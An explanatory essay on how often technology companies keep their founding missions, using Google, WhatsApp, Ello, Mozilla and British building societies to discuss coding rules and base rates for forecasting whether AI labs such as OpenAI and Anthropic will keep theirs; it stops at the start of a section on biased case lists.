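# How Often Tech Companies Keep Their Founding Missions, and What This Implies for AI Labs

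## Founding missions and the pressures of growth

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, two doctoral students at Stanford University, published *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, which described their prototype, Google. In an appendix they explained why they distrusted advertising, which funded most commercial search engines. Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phone calls distract drivers, and an engine paid by phone sellers would have trouble justifying that result to them. Brin and Page expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". They worried most about bias that nobody notices, such as a small ranking bonus for friendly companies. They wanted at least one competitive search engine to stay "transparent and in the academic realm".

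About two years later Google was selling advertisements. It announced a programme for large sponsors in August 2000 and opened AdWords, a self-service version, on 23 October, according to the press release in History of Information's *Google Launches AdWords*. Internet News' *Google Launches Self-Service Ad Program* (2000) reported that the new ads were text only, appeared to the right of the search results and cost $10 to $15 per thousand displays. The large sponsors' links ran above the results. When Google went public in 2004, Page wrote in its *Founders' IPO Letter* that advertising was its "principal source of revenue". He also wrote that Google took no payment for its search results and labelled its ads clearly.

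The record does not clearly show a betrayal. The 1998 appendix was an argument in a research paper written before the company existed, so it was not a company commitment, and in it Brin and Page granted that some advertisers would always have money to spend. Their 2004 statements were narrower and easier to check.

A founding mission is the purpose that a company states early on, beyond making money. Many technology companies have one, and most of them eventually reach a point where keeping it is expensive. How often the mission survives has become a pressing question because two artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), announced a duty to humanity and adopted unusual ownership arrangements to protect it. In June 2026, OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing (AP, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026)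 describes Anthropic's own listing, which was completed in November.

### From statement to control right

Companies often use similar words for promises of very different legal weight. A mission statement carries the least. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says its mission is "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?*, by the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026), sets this sentence beside two similar ones. A sentence like that commits the company to no particular act, and the company can rewrite it at will.

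A pledge is a specific promise about conduct that an outsider can check, such as Google's assurance about unpaid search results. A company that breaks a pledge can lose its users' trust, and in the United States the Federal Trade Commission can treat a false promise to consumers as a deceptive practice. But a company can usually withdraw a pledge for the future by announcing the change.

A charter clause is part of a company's certificate of incorporation, the legal document that creates the company. Anthropic's certificate commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Changing a charter normally takes a board proposal and a shareholder vote, so how long a clause lasts depends on the people who hold the votes. OpenAI's Charter, in which the company wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", is a published statement of principles,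 not its certificate of incorporation. Publishing such a statement does not by itself create a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act in someone else's interest.

A control right is the power to choose directors or block a decision. Companies often attach it to a special voting share, which has more votes than ordinary shares or different rights to elect directors. Anthropic has a single "Class T" share that carries no claim on profits and never expires (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds this share and uses it to elect a majority of the board. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, also has a special class of share that would let it control the board even if it sold its 26% stake, according to Bracy (2026), a critic of the arrangement, in *We got California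 to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

More legally binding commitments are not necessarily more precise. A company can easily revoke an exact promise such as "We take no payment for search results." A commitment to "the long-term benefit of humanity" is hard to remove from a charter, but almost any decision can be said to serve it. A control right specifies only who decides, so the mission depends on what that person wants.

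### Who governs a company

In an ordinary American corporation, the shareholders elect a board of directors. The board appoints the chief executive and approves the largest decisions, and its members owe fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. Many large companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts have settled much of what those duties mean.

One Delaware case shows how little protection a mission gets from good intentions alone. Craigslist, the classified advertising site, was a for-profit corporation that left most of its possible revenue uncollected. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, owned all of it except for 28.4%, which the auction company eBay had bought in 2004. In 2008 the two men took three steps against eBay:

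- They staggered the board elections, so that only one of the three seats came up at a time.
- They adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it ruinous for an outsider to buy more shares.
- They offered one new share for every five to any holder who gave craigslist first refusal on a later sale. They accepted the offer themselves and eBay declined, which cut its stake to 24.9%.

That last figure was deliberate. Craigslist let shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate, so with three seats open at once, a holder needed 25% to be sure of filling one. Chancellor William Chandler's opinion, published by the Delaware Courts, cites evidence that the two men chose the ratio to leave eBay just short of that threshold.

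Chandler let the staggered board stand and struck down the other two measures, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. He wrote that directors of a for-profit Delaware corporation cannot use a poison pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization", as quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010). Many commentators took the ruling to mean that profit is the only lawful aim of a for-profit company, according to *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* (2017). The ruling had a milder effect in practice, because Newmark and Buckmaster still held more than 70% of the shares and still kept eBay from electing a director on its own. Their votes protected craigslist's way of doing business, even though the court gave no weight to its public-spirited culture.

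The public benefit corporation (PBC) partly addresses this problem. It is a for-profit company whose directors must by law weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Shareholders still elect a PBC's board unless someone else has that right.

Founders can keep control of a company after it lists by holding shares with extra votes. When Google listed, Brin, Page and other early holders kept shares with ten votes each, while the shares sold to the public had one. The two founders and their chief executive, Eric Schmidt, were to have 37.6% of the votes, and executives and directors together 61.4%. Page wrote in Google's *2011 Founders' Letter* that the purpose was freedom to focus on the long term. Such arrangements have become more common. According to figures that Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of companies that listed in the United States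 in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Founders' votes keep outsiders from changing a company's course, but the founders can still change it themselves. Google, for example, began selling advertisements four years before it listed.

The votes may also belong to a body with no owners, such as a foundation or a trust. A foundation is a nonprofit organisation with a stated purpose and its own board. In a trust, trustees hold property or powers for the benefit of others. Either can hold shares in a company, or only the right to choose its directors, and the board members or trustees usually have no personal claim on the profits. Anthropic combines a trust with founder control. Besides the trust's share, it has a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything else. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders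 holds that share. Members of the public who buy Anthropic stock get a claim on its profits but almost no say in its decisions.

### When the mission costs money

A pressure event is a moment when a company must give something up to keep its mission. Five kinds recur, and different people gain from a weaker mission in each.

Venture capital firms usually invest early in a company's life, using money that their own backers expect back, typically within about ten years. They therefore need the company to be sold or listed, and often take board seats to help bring that about. They gain from whatever raises the price when that happens. There is little good evidence on how often this changes a company's mission, but there are vivid anecdotes. Ries (2026), in *I wrote the playbook that built Big Tech*, told of a scientist whose recruits kept asking what would happen if investors fired him, and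 of nearly a thousand people who gathered to mourn a founder's removal from his own company. Ries named neither man, and he has a book and a stock exchange based on the idea that investors ruin good companies. His account is fair evidence that founders worry about investor pressure, but it doesn't show how often that pressure changes a mission.

A company's revenue model often affects its mission more than any investor does. A free service with millions of users has to charge someone, and whoever pays gains influence over the company's priorities. At Google, advertisers and shareholders gained. Searchers kept a free service and, if Brin and Page were right in 1998, accepted a risk of bias they could not detect. Companies tend to choose a revenue model while they are small, before anyone has thought about special shares.

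An initial public offering, or IPO, is a company's first sale of shares on a stock exchange. Early investors and employees can then sell their shares, so they gain from anything that raises the price, and the new shareholders have mostly bought for the return. In Google's 2004 IPO letter, Page wrote that outside pressure tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations, and he declined to forecast Google's earnings. Such letters have since become standard at technology companies, according to Quartz's *The Google founders’ 2004 IPO letter has imitators even today*, which compared Google's letter with one from the craft marketplace Etsy.

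A takeover offer tests the shareholders themselves. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, built a model in which a founder sells her company to the public. The company can then act "clean", or it can act "dirty" and earn more while harming outsiders. Each shareholder gives some weight, between 0 and 1, to harm for which he feels responsible. He votes for clean if

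weight > (dirty profit − clean profit) ÷ damage.

Suppose a company earns 90 if it runs clean and 100 if it runs dirty, and running dirty does 40 of damage. Running clean gives up 10 of profit to avoid 40 of harm, so every shareholder who gives the harm a weight above a quarter votes for clean. A bidder who plans to run the company dirty then offers 95 for it. Someone who holds one share in a million knows that his sale will not decide the outcome, so he feels no responsibility for it and takes the better price. If enough shareholders do the same, the company turns dirty even though most of them would have voted against it. Together they gain 5, and the bidder gains another 5.

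Hart and Zingales called the tendency "amoral drift". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that it can happen without a takeover bid, because boards that fear one adopt the profitable policy first, and many directors believe the law requires it anyway. A founder can resist with a charter provision, shares with unequal votes or a board modelled on a charitable foundation's, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders. Hart and Zingales's model shows that a mission can fail even among decent people, but it contains no data on how often this happens. In an earlier draft, *Should a Company Pursue Shareholder Value?* (2016), they said only that public companies "may" tend to behave less ethically over time.

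Competition can weaken a founding promise without a takeover offer or a vote. When managers see customers and staff leaving for a competitor that never made the promise, they relax it through ordinary business decisions, which a charter clause or a special share can do little to prevent. Investors gain from that, but the *Harvard Law Review* chapter puts more weight on "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers with a large stake in future profits. Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from Microsoft and the staff brought him back within days. This is one episode at one company, but some suppliers are certainly also owners. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers financing to help pay for it, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock on 20 November 2026, Zinner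 reported. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares without votes, but a supplier of scarce computing power may have influence without them.

### Why a forecaster starts with past cases

Lévesque concluded that the leading AI companies, whatever their legal structure, all settle conflicts "in favor of financial interest". She may be right, but she compared only three companies, all in one industry that needs enormous amounts of capital. A forecaster cannot use her comparison to estimate how often missions give way in general, or to predict whether a fourth company would behave the same way.

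To estimate whether a company will keep its founding mission, a forecaster needs a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a group of comparable past cases, called the reference class. For example, if 40 software companies promised never to carry advertising and 28 had dropped the promise ten years later, the base rate of breaking it within ten years is 28 out of 40, or 70%. If the forecaster counts only the ten companies whose founders kept control, and five of those broke the promise, the rate is 50%. Both figures are correct for their groups, and much of the work is deciding which group the new company belongs to.

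Judging whether founders mean what they say may not improve a forecast much, because they generally do. Brin and Page had no company to promote when they wrote their appendix, and there is little reason to doubt them. Sincerity helps a forecast only if it was more common among companies that kept their promises than among those that broke them, and the forecast should move more when that difference is larger. In the imaginary group, 30% of companies kept the promise, or odds of 3 to 7. If 90% of the keepers and 80% of the breakers had seemed sincere at the start, a sincere founder multiplies the odds by 90 ÷ 80, and the chance of keeping the promise rises from 30% to about 33%. A feature found in 40% of keepers and 20% of breakers would double the odds and raise the chance to 46%. The founder who made the promise may also be gone by the time it becomes expensive to keep.

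The serious objection to using a base rate is that AI companies have no true precedents. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter raises the question of whether the usual understanding of private or socially minded companies applies to them at all. They need extraordinary amounts of capital, and some have extraordinary share structures. Both are reasons to adjust the base rate, but in opposite directions, which makes it more useful to have a number to start from.

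## Deciding whether a mission was kept, diluted or abandoned

In the imaginary group of 40 software companies, 28 dropped a promise never to carry advertising, but that count depends on what counts as an advertisement. If one researcher includes sponsored links and another does not, they can get different base rates from the same companies. Social scientists handle this by coding, which means writing rules for sorting cases into categories and having two people apply them separately. If their answers differ a lot, the rules need more work.

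### What to record about each promise

The unit of analysis is one promise by one company. A company's values are too vague to use, because two coders would pick different ones, and most mission statements are also too vague. *Anchors Aweigh* (Grimes, Williams and Zhao, 2019) reports that in 2017 Facebook replaced its aim of making the world "more open and connected" with one about building community. A coder can see that the wording changed, but not whether Facebook ever broke the original promise.

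A company that made three promises gets three entries. For each one the coder records:

- the exact wording, where the company published it, and when
- the reason the company gave for it at the time
- who could change it: an employee with access to the website, the board, a shareholder vote, a future buyer
- the first serious pressure event and its date
- what the company then did, and when
- the date on which the coder checked

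The wording of a promise should come from a stored copy, because companies edit their web pages. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, is one source. *Firefox clarifies data licensing rights over user input* (Wheeler, 2025) records a change to the browser's terms dated 1 March 2025 and quotes the language before and after. A pressure event is serious if someone with the power to change the promise stood to make money by changing it. This includes a sale to an advertising company but not a week of bad press.

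Defining a promise in advance also helps. A sensible threshold is that the company showed the statement to people deciding whether to use its product, which excludes an aside in an interview.

### Tests for the three outcomes

A mission is kept if users can still safely rely on its original wording, diluted if they can safely rely on only part of it, and abandoned if they can no longer rely on any of it. Harder cases need additional rules.

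| What the coder finds | Outcome | Date to record |
|---|---|---|
| The company softens the wording, though its conduct still fits the original | Diluted | The day of the edit |
| The company publishes a narrower promise, covering fewer products, users or kinds of conduct | Diluted | The day the narrower promise takes effect |
| The old wording stays up, but the company does what it ruled out | Abandoned | The first contrary act |
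| The company deletes the promise and puts nothing checkable in its place | Abandoned | The day of the deletion |
| The company closes without having broken the promise | Kept, marked "closed" | The day it closed |

Quietly rewording a mission counts as dilution even when the company's conduct stays the same, because users can no longer hold the company to the original wording. Narrowing a mission counts as dilution only if the company has replaced the original with a narrower written commitment. Otherwise, a coder could call almost any breach a dilution by pointing to further breaches the company has not yet committed.

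If a company closes while still keeping its mission, the coder records the closing date, because nobody knows what the company would have done under more pressure. Any rate calculated from the data has to allow for this and count the company as neither a success nor a failure.

### WhatsApp's promise of no advertising

Former Yahoo employees Jan Koum and Brian Acton launched the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009. Threema's *Online Ads and Data Privacy* (2025) dates Koum's post "Why we don't sell ads" to 18 June 2012. The title describes a policy and does not strictly promise anything about the future. But Mother Jones' *WhatsApp, Bought by Facebook for $19 Billion, Promotes a Radical Anti-Corporate Message* (2014) reports that new users saw a link to the post when they downloaded the app in early 2014, so it passes the threshold. Because it was only a blog post, whoever ran the company could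 drop it.

The pressure event was Facebook's announcement on 19 February 2014 that it would buy WhatsApp, which then had about 450 million users, for $19 billion. Facebook depended on advertising revenue. Earlier pressure from investors had been light, since WhatsApp had only one, Sequoia Capital, and had spent none of Sequoia's money, according to TechCentral's *WhatsApp founders hated ads*. Facebook said it would let WhatsApp run mostly independently, and Koum called the deal a "partnership", according to Scientific American's *Do Words Match Deeds for WhatsApp CEO?*

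In January 2016 WhatsApp dropped its 99-cent annual fee, saying that many of its nearly one billion users had no debit card (Fortune, 2016). In August 2016 it began sharing data with Facebook, and Griffin (2016), in *WhatsApp data sharing with Facebook*, contrasted that decision with the 2012 post. On 16 June 2025 Facebook's parent company, Meta, announced advertisements in WhatsApp's Updates tab, which it said 1.5 billion people used daily (Fortune, 2025).

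Under the rules above, the promise of no advertising was kept for 13 years and then abandoned. A lenient coder would object that part of the promise survived, because the advertisements stayed out of people's conversations. The technology writer M.G. Siegler acknowledged this but expected more advertisements to follow. He thought people could argue about whether the advertisements breached "some sort of actual agreement", but had no doubt that they shattered the spirit of the early company. Under the rule on narrowing, the promise still counts as abandoned, because announcing where advertisements will appear does not commit Meta to keeping them out of conversations next year.

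The harder disagreement is over when the promise was broken. Koum's main complaint in 2012 was that companies that sell advertising have their engineers mine personal data (reproduced in Gruber, 2025). By that standard, the promise was broken in August 2016, two and a half years after the sale. A coder who looked only for advertisements would still have marked it as kept in 2024.

### Ello's charter

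The social network Ello opened on 7 August 2014 with 90 users and a promise to carry no advertising. By late October it had more than a million users. It then became a public benefit corporation and announced that its charter barred it, and any future buyer, from making money by selling advertisements or user data. In the same announcement, Ello (2014) reported raising $5.5 million from investors, who had signed a letter endorsing the charter. The company presented the change as protection against those investors, and The New York Times (2014) quoted it as saying that none of them could force it to take an attractive financial deal.

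That was roughly true of any single investor, but Ello called such demands "legally impossible". The Conversation pointed out at the time that the charter would bind the company only until someone changed it. Ello's entry should therefore have "charter amendment" in the field for who could change the promise. Amending a charter is much harder than changing a blog post, but the people who could do it included those with the most to gain.

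The public promise was also broader than the legal one. The charter, as reproduced by DomainGang, barred Ello from selling "user-specific data" and from making agreements to show "paid advertising on behalf of a third party". Ello could have sold statistics about its users without breaching the data clause, although its press release had ruled out making any money from user data. One coder using the charter and another using the press release could therefore reach different outcomes without either making a mistake, so coders should enter the two promises separately.

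Ello was offline by January 2024, when Reece (2024) quoted a post-mortem by the writer Andy Baio. Baio had worried that outside funding would tie Ello to its investors instead of its community, and that money and pressure would eventually push it to do something its founders did not want. He may have been right about the incentives, but to record a promise as diluted or abandoned, the coder needs evidence that Ello ran an advertisement, sold data or amended its charter. If she finds none, she records the advertising ban as kept and closed. The data promise needs one more check, because a failing company may have little left to sell besides its user records.

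### Mozilla and the word "sell"

Mozilla, which makes Firefox and belongs to a nonprofit foundation, used to promise on its website that Firefox would never sell personal data. Its answer to a question about this was "Nope. Never have, never will", followed by "That's a promise." Those words were still in a copy saved on 30 January 2025, according to *Firefox deletes promise to never sell personal data* (2025), but Mozilla removed them within about a month.

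Mozilla soon explained why in *An update on our terms of use*. It argued that some laws define a sale of data more broadly than most people do. Under California's privacy act, for example, a sale includes disclosing or sharing personal information in exchange for money or anything else of value. Mozilla wrote that it still did not sell data "in the way that most people think about 'selling data'", but that it shared some data with partners to keep Firefox commercially viable, in connection with optional ads on the new-tab page and sponsored search suggestions. It said it stripped out identifying details, shared only totals, or used technology designed to protect privacy.

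Many users were unconvinced. *An Update on our Terms of Use*, which Mozilla employee AshleyT posted on the company's forum, drew 146 replies. Several people replied that California's definition described exactly what they did not want Firefox to do. One objected to any sale to advertisers, however anonymous the data. Another linked to the log of edits to Mozilla's website, which shows that a similar assurance was removed from the answer about whether Firefox was free. The log is better evidence than the complaints because it shows the old wording, the new wording and the date of the change.

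A strict coder would enter "abandoned" because Mozilla deleted an absolute promise and refused to restore it, while a lenient one would enter "diluted" because a weaker assurance replaced it. "Diluted" fits the rules slightly better, because an auditor could check the promise to strip out identifying details, although what "most people think" is hard to check. The coder should record that there is no obvious pressure event to date, only a standing need for revenue.

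A third coder might say that Mozilla broke its promise before 2025, because "never have" is a claim about the past. If Mozilla's arrangements with its partners already met California's definition of a sale, the company broke its promise when it made those arrangements, and the 2025 edit only made the wording match its practice. Mozilla did not say that they met the definition, only that competing definitions left businesses unsure. The coder therefore has to choose between the ordinary and the legal meaning of "sell" before looking at the evidence. The ordinary meaning at the time of the promise is the better choice, because users relied on it.

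The entry should leave out motive. LWN (2025), a news site for free-software developers, quoted an analyst who doubted that Mozilla was "going evil" and called the change clumsy. He may well be right, but a company could delete the same sentence out of either clumsiness or cynicism.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Suppose two coders each sort 50 promises and agree on 40 of them, or 80%. Some of that agreement is luck. If the first coder marked 20 as kept, 15 as diluted and 15 as abandoned, and the second marked 20, 10 and 20, then sorting at random in those proportions would produce agreement on

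(0.4 × 0.4) + (0.3 × 0.2) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 34%.

Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for this purpose, measures how far the coders got from luck towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (0.80 − 0.34) ÷ (1 − 0.34) = 0.70.

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Researchers who code texts often want about 0.8 before they rely on the results, so a kappa of 0.70 is a reason to examine the ten disputed promises. Suppose that in six of them one coder chose "diluted" and the other "abandoned". If the two outcomes are merged into "not kept", the coders agree on 46 of 50 promises. Chance alone would now produce 52% agreement, and kappa rises to 0.83. The forecaster can then put more trust in the share of promises that companies failed to keep than in the share they abandoned.

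The three real cases follow the same pattern. A strict coder finds two promises abandoned and one kept, while a lenient coder finds two diluted and one kept. The abandonment rate is two in three for the strict coder and zero for the lenient one, but both find that two of the three companies did not fully keep their promises. Three cases are far too few for a base rate, but a forecaster with a longer list should publish the strict and lenient figures side by side and compare the coders' dates as well as their outcomes.

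Two coders can agree perfectly and still share a bias. If both know that a nonprofit foundation owns Mozilla, they may judge it more leniently, which would distort any later comparison of ownership structures. The simplest protection is to have different people code the outcomes and the ownership structures, and to finalize the outcomes first.

### Changed methods and changed purposes

Not every change to a company's mission is a failure. Companies have to adapt, and a promise that made sense for 50 employees can be foolish for 50,000. Grimes and his co-authors allow for this in their account of mission drift, which they define as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and what they consider central to it. Outsiders then judge separately whether the organisation is being true to itself and whether it is responding to a changing world, so an act can fail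 the first test and still pass the second.

The examples Grimes and colleagues give are persuasive but limited. Netflix moved from distributing other companies' films to making its own, and prospered. The video rental chain Blockbuster was slow to leave its old business, launched online rental only in 2004, and seemed out of touch. They also described how companies reconcile a change of direction with their earlier mission after making it. In what they call "abstracting", a company describes itself more broadly so that its old and new activities both fit, as when Tesla Motors became Tesla.

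If drift exists only where outsiders perceive it, a company with good public relations will appear to a coder to have kept promises that it broke. Drift may also benefit people other than those who received the promise. Grimes (2019), writing for investors, argued that drift need not be undesirable from their perspective, but Koum made his promise to WhatsApp's users. The three scholars conceded that they did not know whether successful drift is good for society. They suggested that researchers compare companies' actions with their published mission statements, which is close to what a coder does.

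Other scholars dispute the definition of drift. Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh?*, objected that most organisations pursue several goals, so one audience may see drift where another sees a company doing its job. They also thought the theory did not clearly separate drift from deliberate strategic change. Bruder, in *From mission drift to practice drift* (2025), reserved the related term "practice drift" for change that an organisation does not intend, notice or want. By that definition, WhatsApp's advertisements are not drift, because Meta introduced them on purpose. A coder does not need to settle this dispute, because she records what a company did and usually cannot see what its managers noticed.

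The coder needs a rule for adaptation. A purpose names who should benefit and how, and a method is one way of bringing that about. The coder takes the purpose from what the company published before the first serious pressure event, so that the company cannot change it later by restating it more abstractly. She then checks whether the same people still get the same benefit, using evidence an outsider can verify. If they do, the company has changed only its method. The promise is then kept if the company never promised that method, and diluted if it did, even if it would otherwise count as "abandoned" under the table. If they do not, the purpose has changed and the promise is abandoned.

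Microfinance, or small loans to poor people, is a good test of the rule. Muhammad Yunus, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for such lending, criticised lenders that became for-profit companies. According to Varendh-Mansson and colleagues, the criticism receded when defenders argued that lenders needed public capital to reach enough of the poor. If the money did reach them, for-profit status was a change of method. Other lenders made larger loans and so moved towards wealthier customers, which changed who benefited, and arguments about growth can't justify that change.

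The same rule applies to WhatsApp. The 99-cent fee was a method, so dropping it broke no promise. Sharing data with Facebook went against the purpose, even though no advertisement had yet appeared. Even advertisements that used no personal data would have gone partly against it, because Koum's post also complained that advertising interrupts people and insults their intelligence. Mozilla's stated purpose was privacy, so the user who disliked all advertising wanted something Mozilla had never promised. Its mission still counts as diluted if the safeguards work.

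A company that kept its mission did not necessarily make the right choice, as Blockbuster shows. The coder marks a promise as broken even if the company was right to break it, because a forecaster wants to know whether people can rely on the next promise. The rule does not work for a purpose as broad as Anthropic's "long-term benefit of humanity". The coder should mark such a purpose as uncodable and code the narrower promises the company made alongside it.

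## Choosing which companies to count and calculating a rate

After settling on coding rules, a forecaster mainly has to choose how closely the past cases should resemble the company she is asking about. A narrow reference class, such as AI laboratories under nonprofit control, may have perhaps only two or three members, so one new case can change the rate a lot. A broad class, such as every company that ever announced a public purpose, has thousands of members and a steady rate. But most of those companies never raised billions of dollars in a funding round, and anyone who uses their rate assumes that this difference doesn't matter.

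Britain's building societies show how much the choice of companies matters. They are mortgage lenders, not technology companies, but a complete list of them exists, and no such list exists for technology pledges. The Building Societies Association's *Mergers and conversions* records when each society merged or converted, and into what, back to 1937, and official figures give the number of societies each year.

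### Ten out of ten

A building society belongs to its members, who are its savers and borrowers. They normally have one vote each, and there are no outside shareholders. Until the 1980s the law let societies do little besides lend members' savings to other members who were buying homes. The Building Societies Act 1986 let members vote to turn their society into a shareholder-owned bank. It took effect on 1 January 1987, according to the Bank of England's *The development of the building societies sector in the 1980s*.

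The temptation to convert came from the societies' reserves, which had reportedly reached £16 billion by the mid-1990s. Members had previously had almost no way to get at that money, as Cook, Deakin and Hughes (2001), in *Mutuality and Corporate Governance*, explained, and a conversion could pay it out as cash or free shares. A court ruling let even recent joiners receive shares, and speculators known as "carpetbaggers" opened accounts in order to vote for conversion. Executives gained too. The chief executive of Cheltenham & Gloucester stood to receive share options worth four times his basic salary when Lloyds Bank bought the society. Borrowers were less keen: at Bradford & Bingley, 60% of the borrowers who voted wanted to keep the society in its customers' hands. (The Building Societies Association and one society helped to fund the research.)

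Ten societies converted between 1989 and 2000, and none of them is an independent company today. That is a rate of 100%, but ten cases cannot show that an eleventh was certain to go the same way. One standard correction starts from a uniform prior, which treats every possible underlying rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before anyone looks at the cases. If an outcome occurred in k of n cases, the estimate is then

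(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2) = 11 ÷ 12 = 92%.

To find out how low the true rate could plausibly be, the forecaster looks for the rate at which ten out of ten would be a one-in-twenty stroke of luck:

rate¹⁰ = 0.05, so rate = 0.05^(1/10) = 74%.

This is the one-sided 95% lower bound. A true rate below 74% would produce ten out of ten less than one time in twenty.

Both figures wrongly treat the ten cases as equivalent. The Building Societies Association's history of the ten shows that Cheltenham & Gloucester, National & Provincial, Bristol & West and Birmingham Midshires never traded as independent banks, because another bank took over each of them at conversion. Only the other six listed on the stock exchange and could have stayed independent. Six out of six gives an estimate of 7 ÷ 8, or 88%, and a lower bound of 61%.

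The calculation also assumes that each company's outcome is unrelated to the others. But Northern Rock, Bradford & Bingley and Alliance & Leicester all lost their independence between February and October 2008, in the same banking crisis. Three cases with a shared cause are weaker evidence than three with unrelated causes, so the true lower bound is below 61%, though there is no simple formula for it.

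### How many societies converted

To estimate how likely a society was to convert, the forecaster needs to count every society that could have converted. Ten out of ten doesn't help, because that list includes only societies that did convert. A ministerial answer in Hansard's *Building Societies*, part of the official record of Parliament, gives 137 societies authorised to take savings at the end of 1986, just before the Act took effect. Ten out of 137 is 7%. The rate is also 7% using the 151 societies on the register, and 8% using the 130 that Cook and colleagues gave for 1988.

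Narrowing the class changes the conversion rate a great deal. Ten of the 15 largest building societies converted, according to Shiwakoti, Iqbal and Funnell in *Organizational Form, Business Strategies and the Demise of Demutualized Building Societies*. The table gives the rate for each group with a 95% Wilson interval, roughly the range of underlying rates that fit the count. Mergers kept changing the ranking, so the split by size is approximate.

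| Reference class | Societies | Converted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All authorised societies | 137 | 10 | 7% | 4% to 13% |
| The 15 largest | 15 | 10 | 67% | 42% to 85% |
| All the others | 122 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 3% |

The broad class gives a precise estimate, but it is far too low for the large societies and too high for the small ones. The narrow class gives a roughly correct estimate with a wide interval. When a feature splits a class this sharply, and a forecaster could have observed it beforehand, she should prefer the narrow class despite the wider interval.

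A researcher who tries enough features will find one that splits any list by outcome. Size is believable here because there is a reason for it to matter, since Shiwakoti and colleagues noted that most of the remaining societies were too small to convert on their own. A clean split between societies north and south of the Thames would deserve less trust because it has no such explanation. It is best to write down the class before looking at the outcomes, and to publish its rate alongside the rates for a wider and a narrower class.

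Some societies became part of a bank without ever voting on becoming one, because they had merged into a society that later converted. Going by the association's list, 33 societies merged into one of the ten between January 1987 and its conversion, and six more got there through an intermediate merger. With the ten themselves, that makes 49 societies whose business passed to shareholders, about a third of those that existed when the Act took effect. The ten took about 80% of the industry's assets with them. In 1987 one expert expected no more than a handful of societies to convert, which was not far off as a count of societies but badly wrong about where most customers' savings would end up. A forecaster has to decide whether to predict the number of societies that convert or the share of savings that moves with them.

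### Losing independence and losing the mission

Independence is a poor proxy for whether a building society kept its mission, even though it is easy to code. A society can abandon its mission while staying independent, or keep its mission after losing its independence.

Abbey National gave up customer ownership in July 1989 and stayed independent until the Spanish bank Santander bought it in November 2004. If its mission was to serve its members, it broke that mission 15 years before it lost its independence. The evidence on conduct is more mixed. In the three years after conversion, the typical former society still made 91% of its loans on homes, compared with more than 93% before. Its funding changed more: the share that came from ordinary savers fell from about 75% to 69%, and it borrowed more on the financial markets. Its median return on equity was 26%, nearly double the 14% at comparable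 societies that had not converted. (All these figures come from Shiwakoti and colleagues.)

Some of that profit came from customers. According to Cook and colleagues, the gap between the interest that societies charged and the interest they paid was 1.55% in 1999, half a percentage point narrower than at the large commercial lenders. They cited an estimate that a typical mortgage payer was worse off within four years of a conversion, even after the windfall. A strict coder would mark the mission as abandoned on the day of conversion, because the surplus now went to different people. A lenient coder would mark it as diluted, because the banks went on lending to home buyers, but wouldn't use the date of the takeover either.

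Many building societies that stayed mutual, meaning owned by their customers, also lost their independence. MPA's *Standard Life comment*, from a mortgage trade magazine, included the assurance that "All 63 building societies in the UK are committed to remaining mutual." There were 63 societies from 2003 to 2005 and 42 in 2024, according to the Building Societies Association's *Building society operational information*. Of the 21 that disappeared, 19 merged into other building societies, Britannia joined the Co-operative's financial business, and Kent Reliance transferred to a new bank company. The pledge was to remain mutual, and at least 61 of the 63 societies (97%) kept it. Counting only the societies that stayed independent would lower the rate to 42 of 63 (67%).

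The 2008 crisis is the best evidence that ownership made some difference. By May 2009, six of the ten former societies belonged to groups that were receiving government support, according to the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Banking Crisis*. The committee judged that building societies had generally run a safer business. But Dunfermline, which had never converted, failed in March 2009, and four other societies had accepted rescue mergers in December 2008. Ten of the 59 societies in the 2007 count had lost their independence by the end of 2010.

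It is hard to say how much of the societies' better record came from their purpose. The law capped their borrowing on the financial markets at half their funds, and most stayed well below the cap. The cap no longer applied to the former societies after they converted, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the legal limit from the effect of ownership.

Some of the losses were also reversible. Britannia took over Bristol & West's branches and savings business in 2005, which returned them to mutual ownership. Virgin Money bought the part of Northern Rock that still took savings and made loans, and Nationwide, the largest building society, bought Virgin Money in October 2024.

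### How a list of cases goes wrong

Few groups of companies have a register this good. Most lists of kept and broken missions start with whatever examples the researcher can remember or find, which leads to predictable errors.

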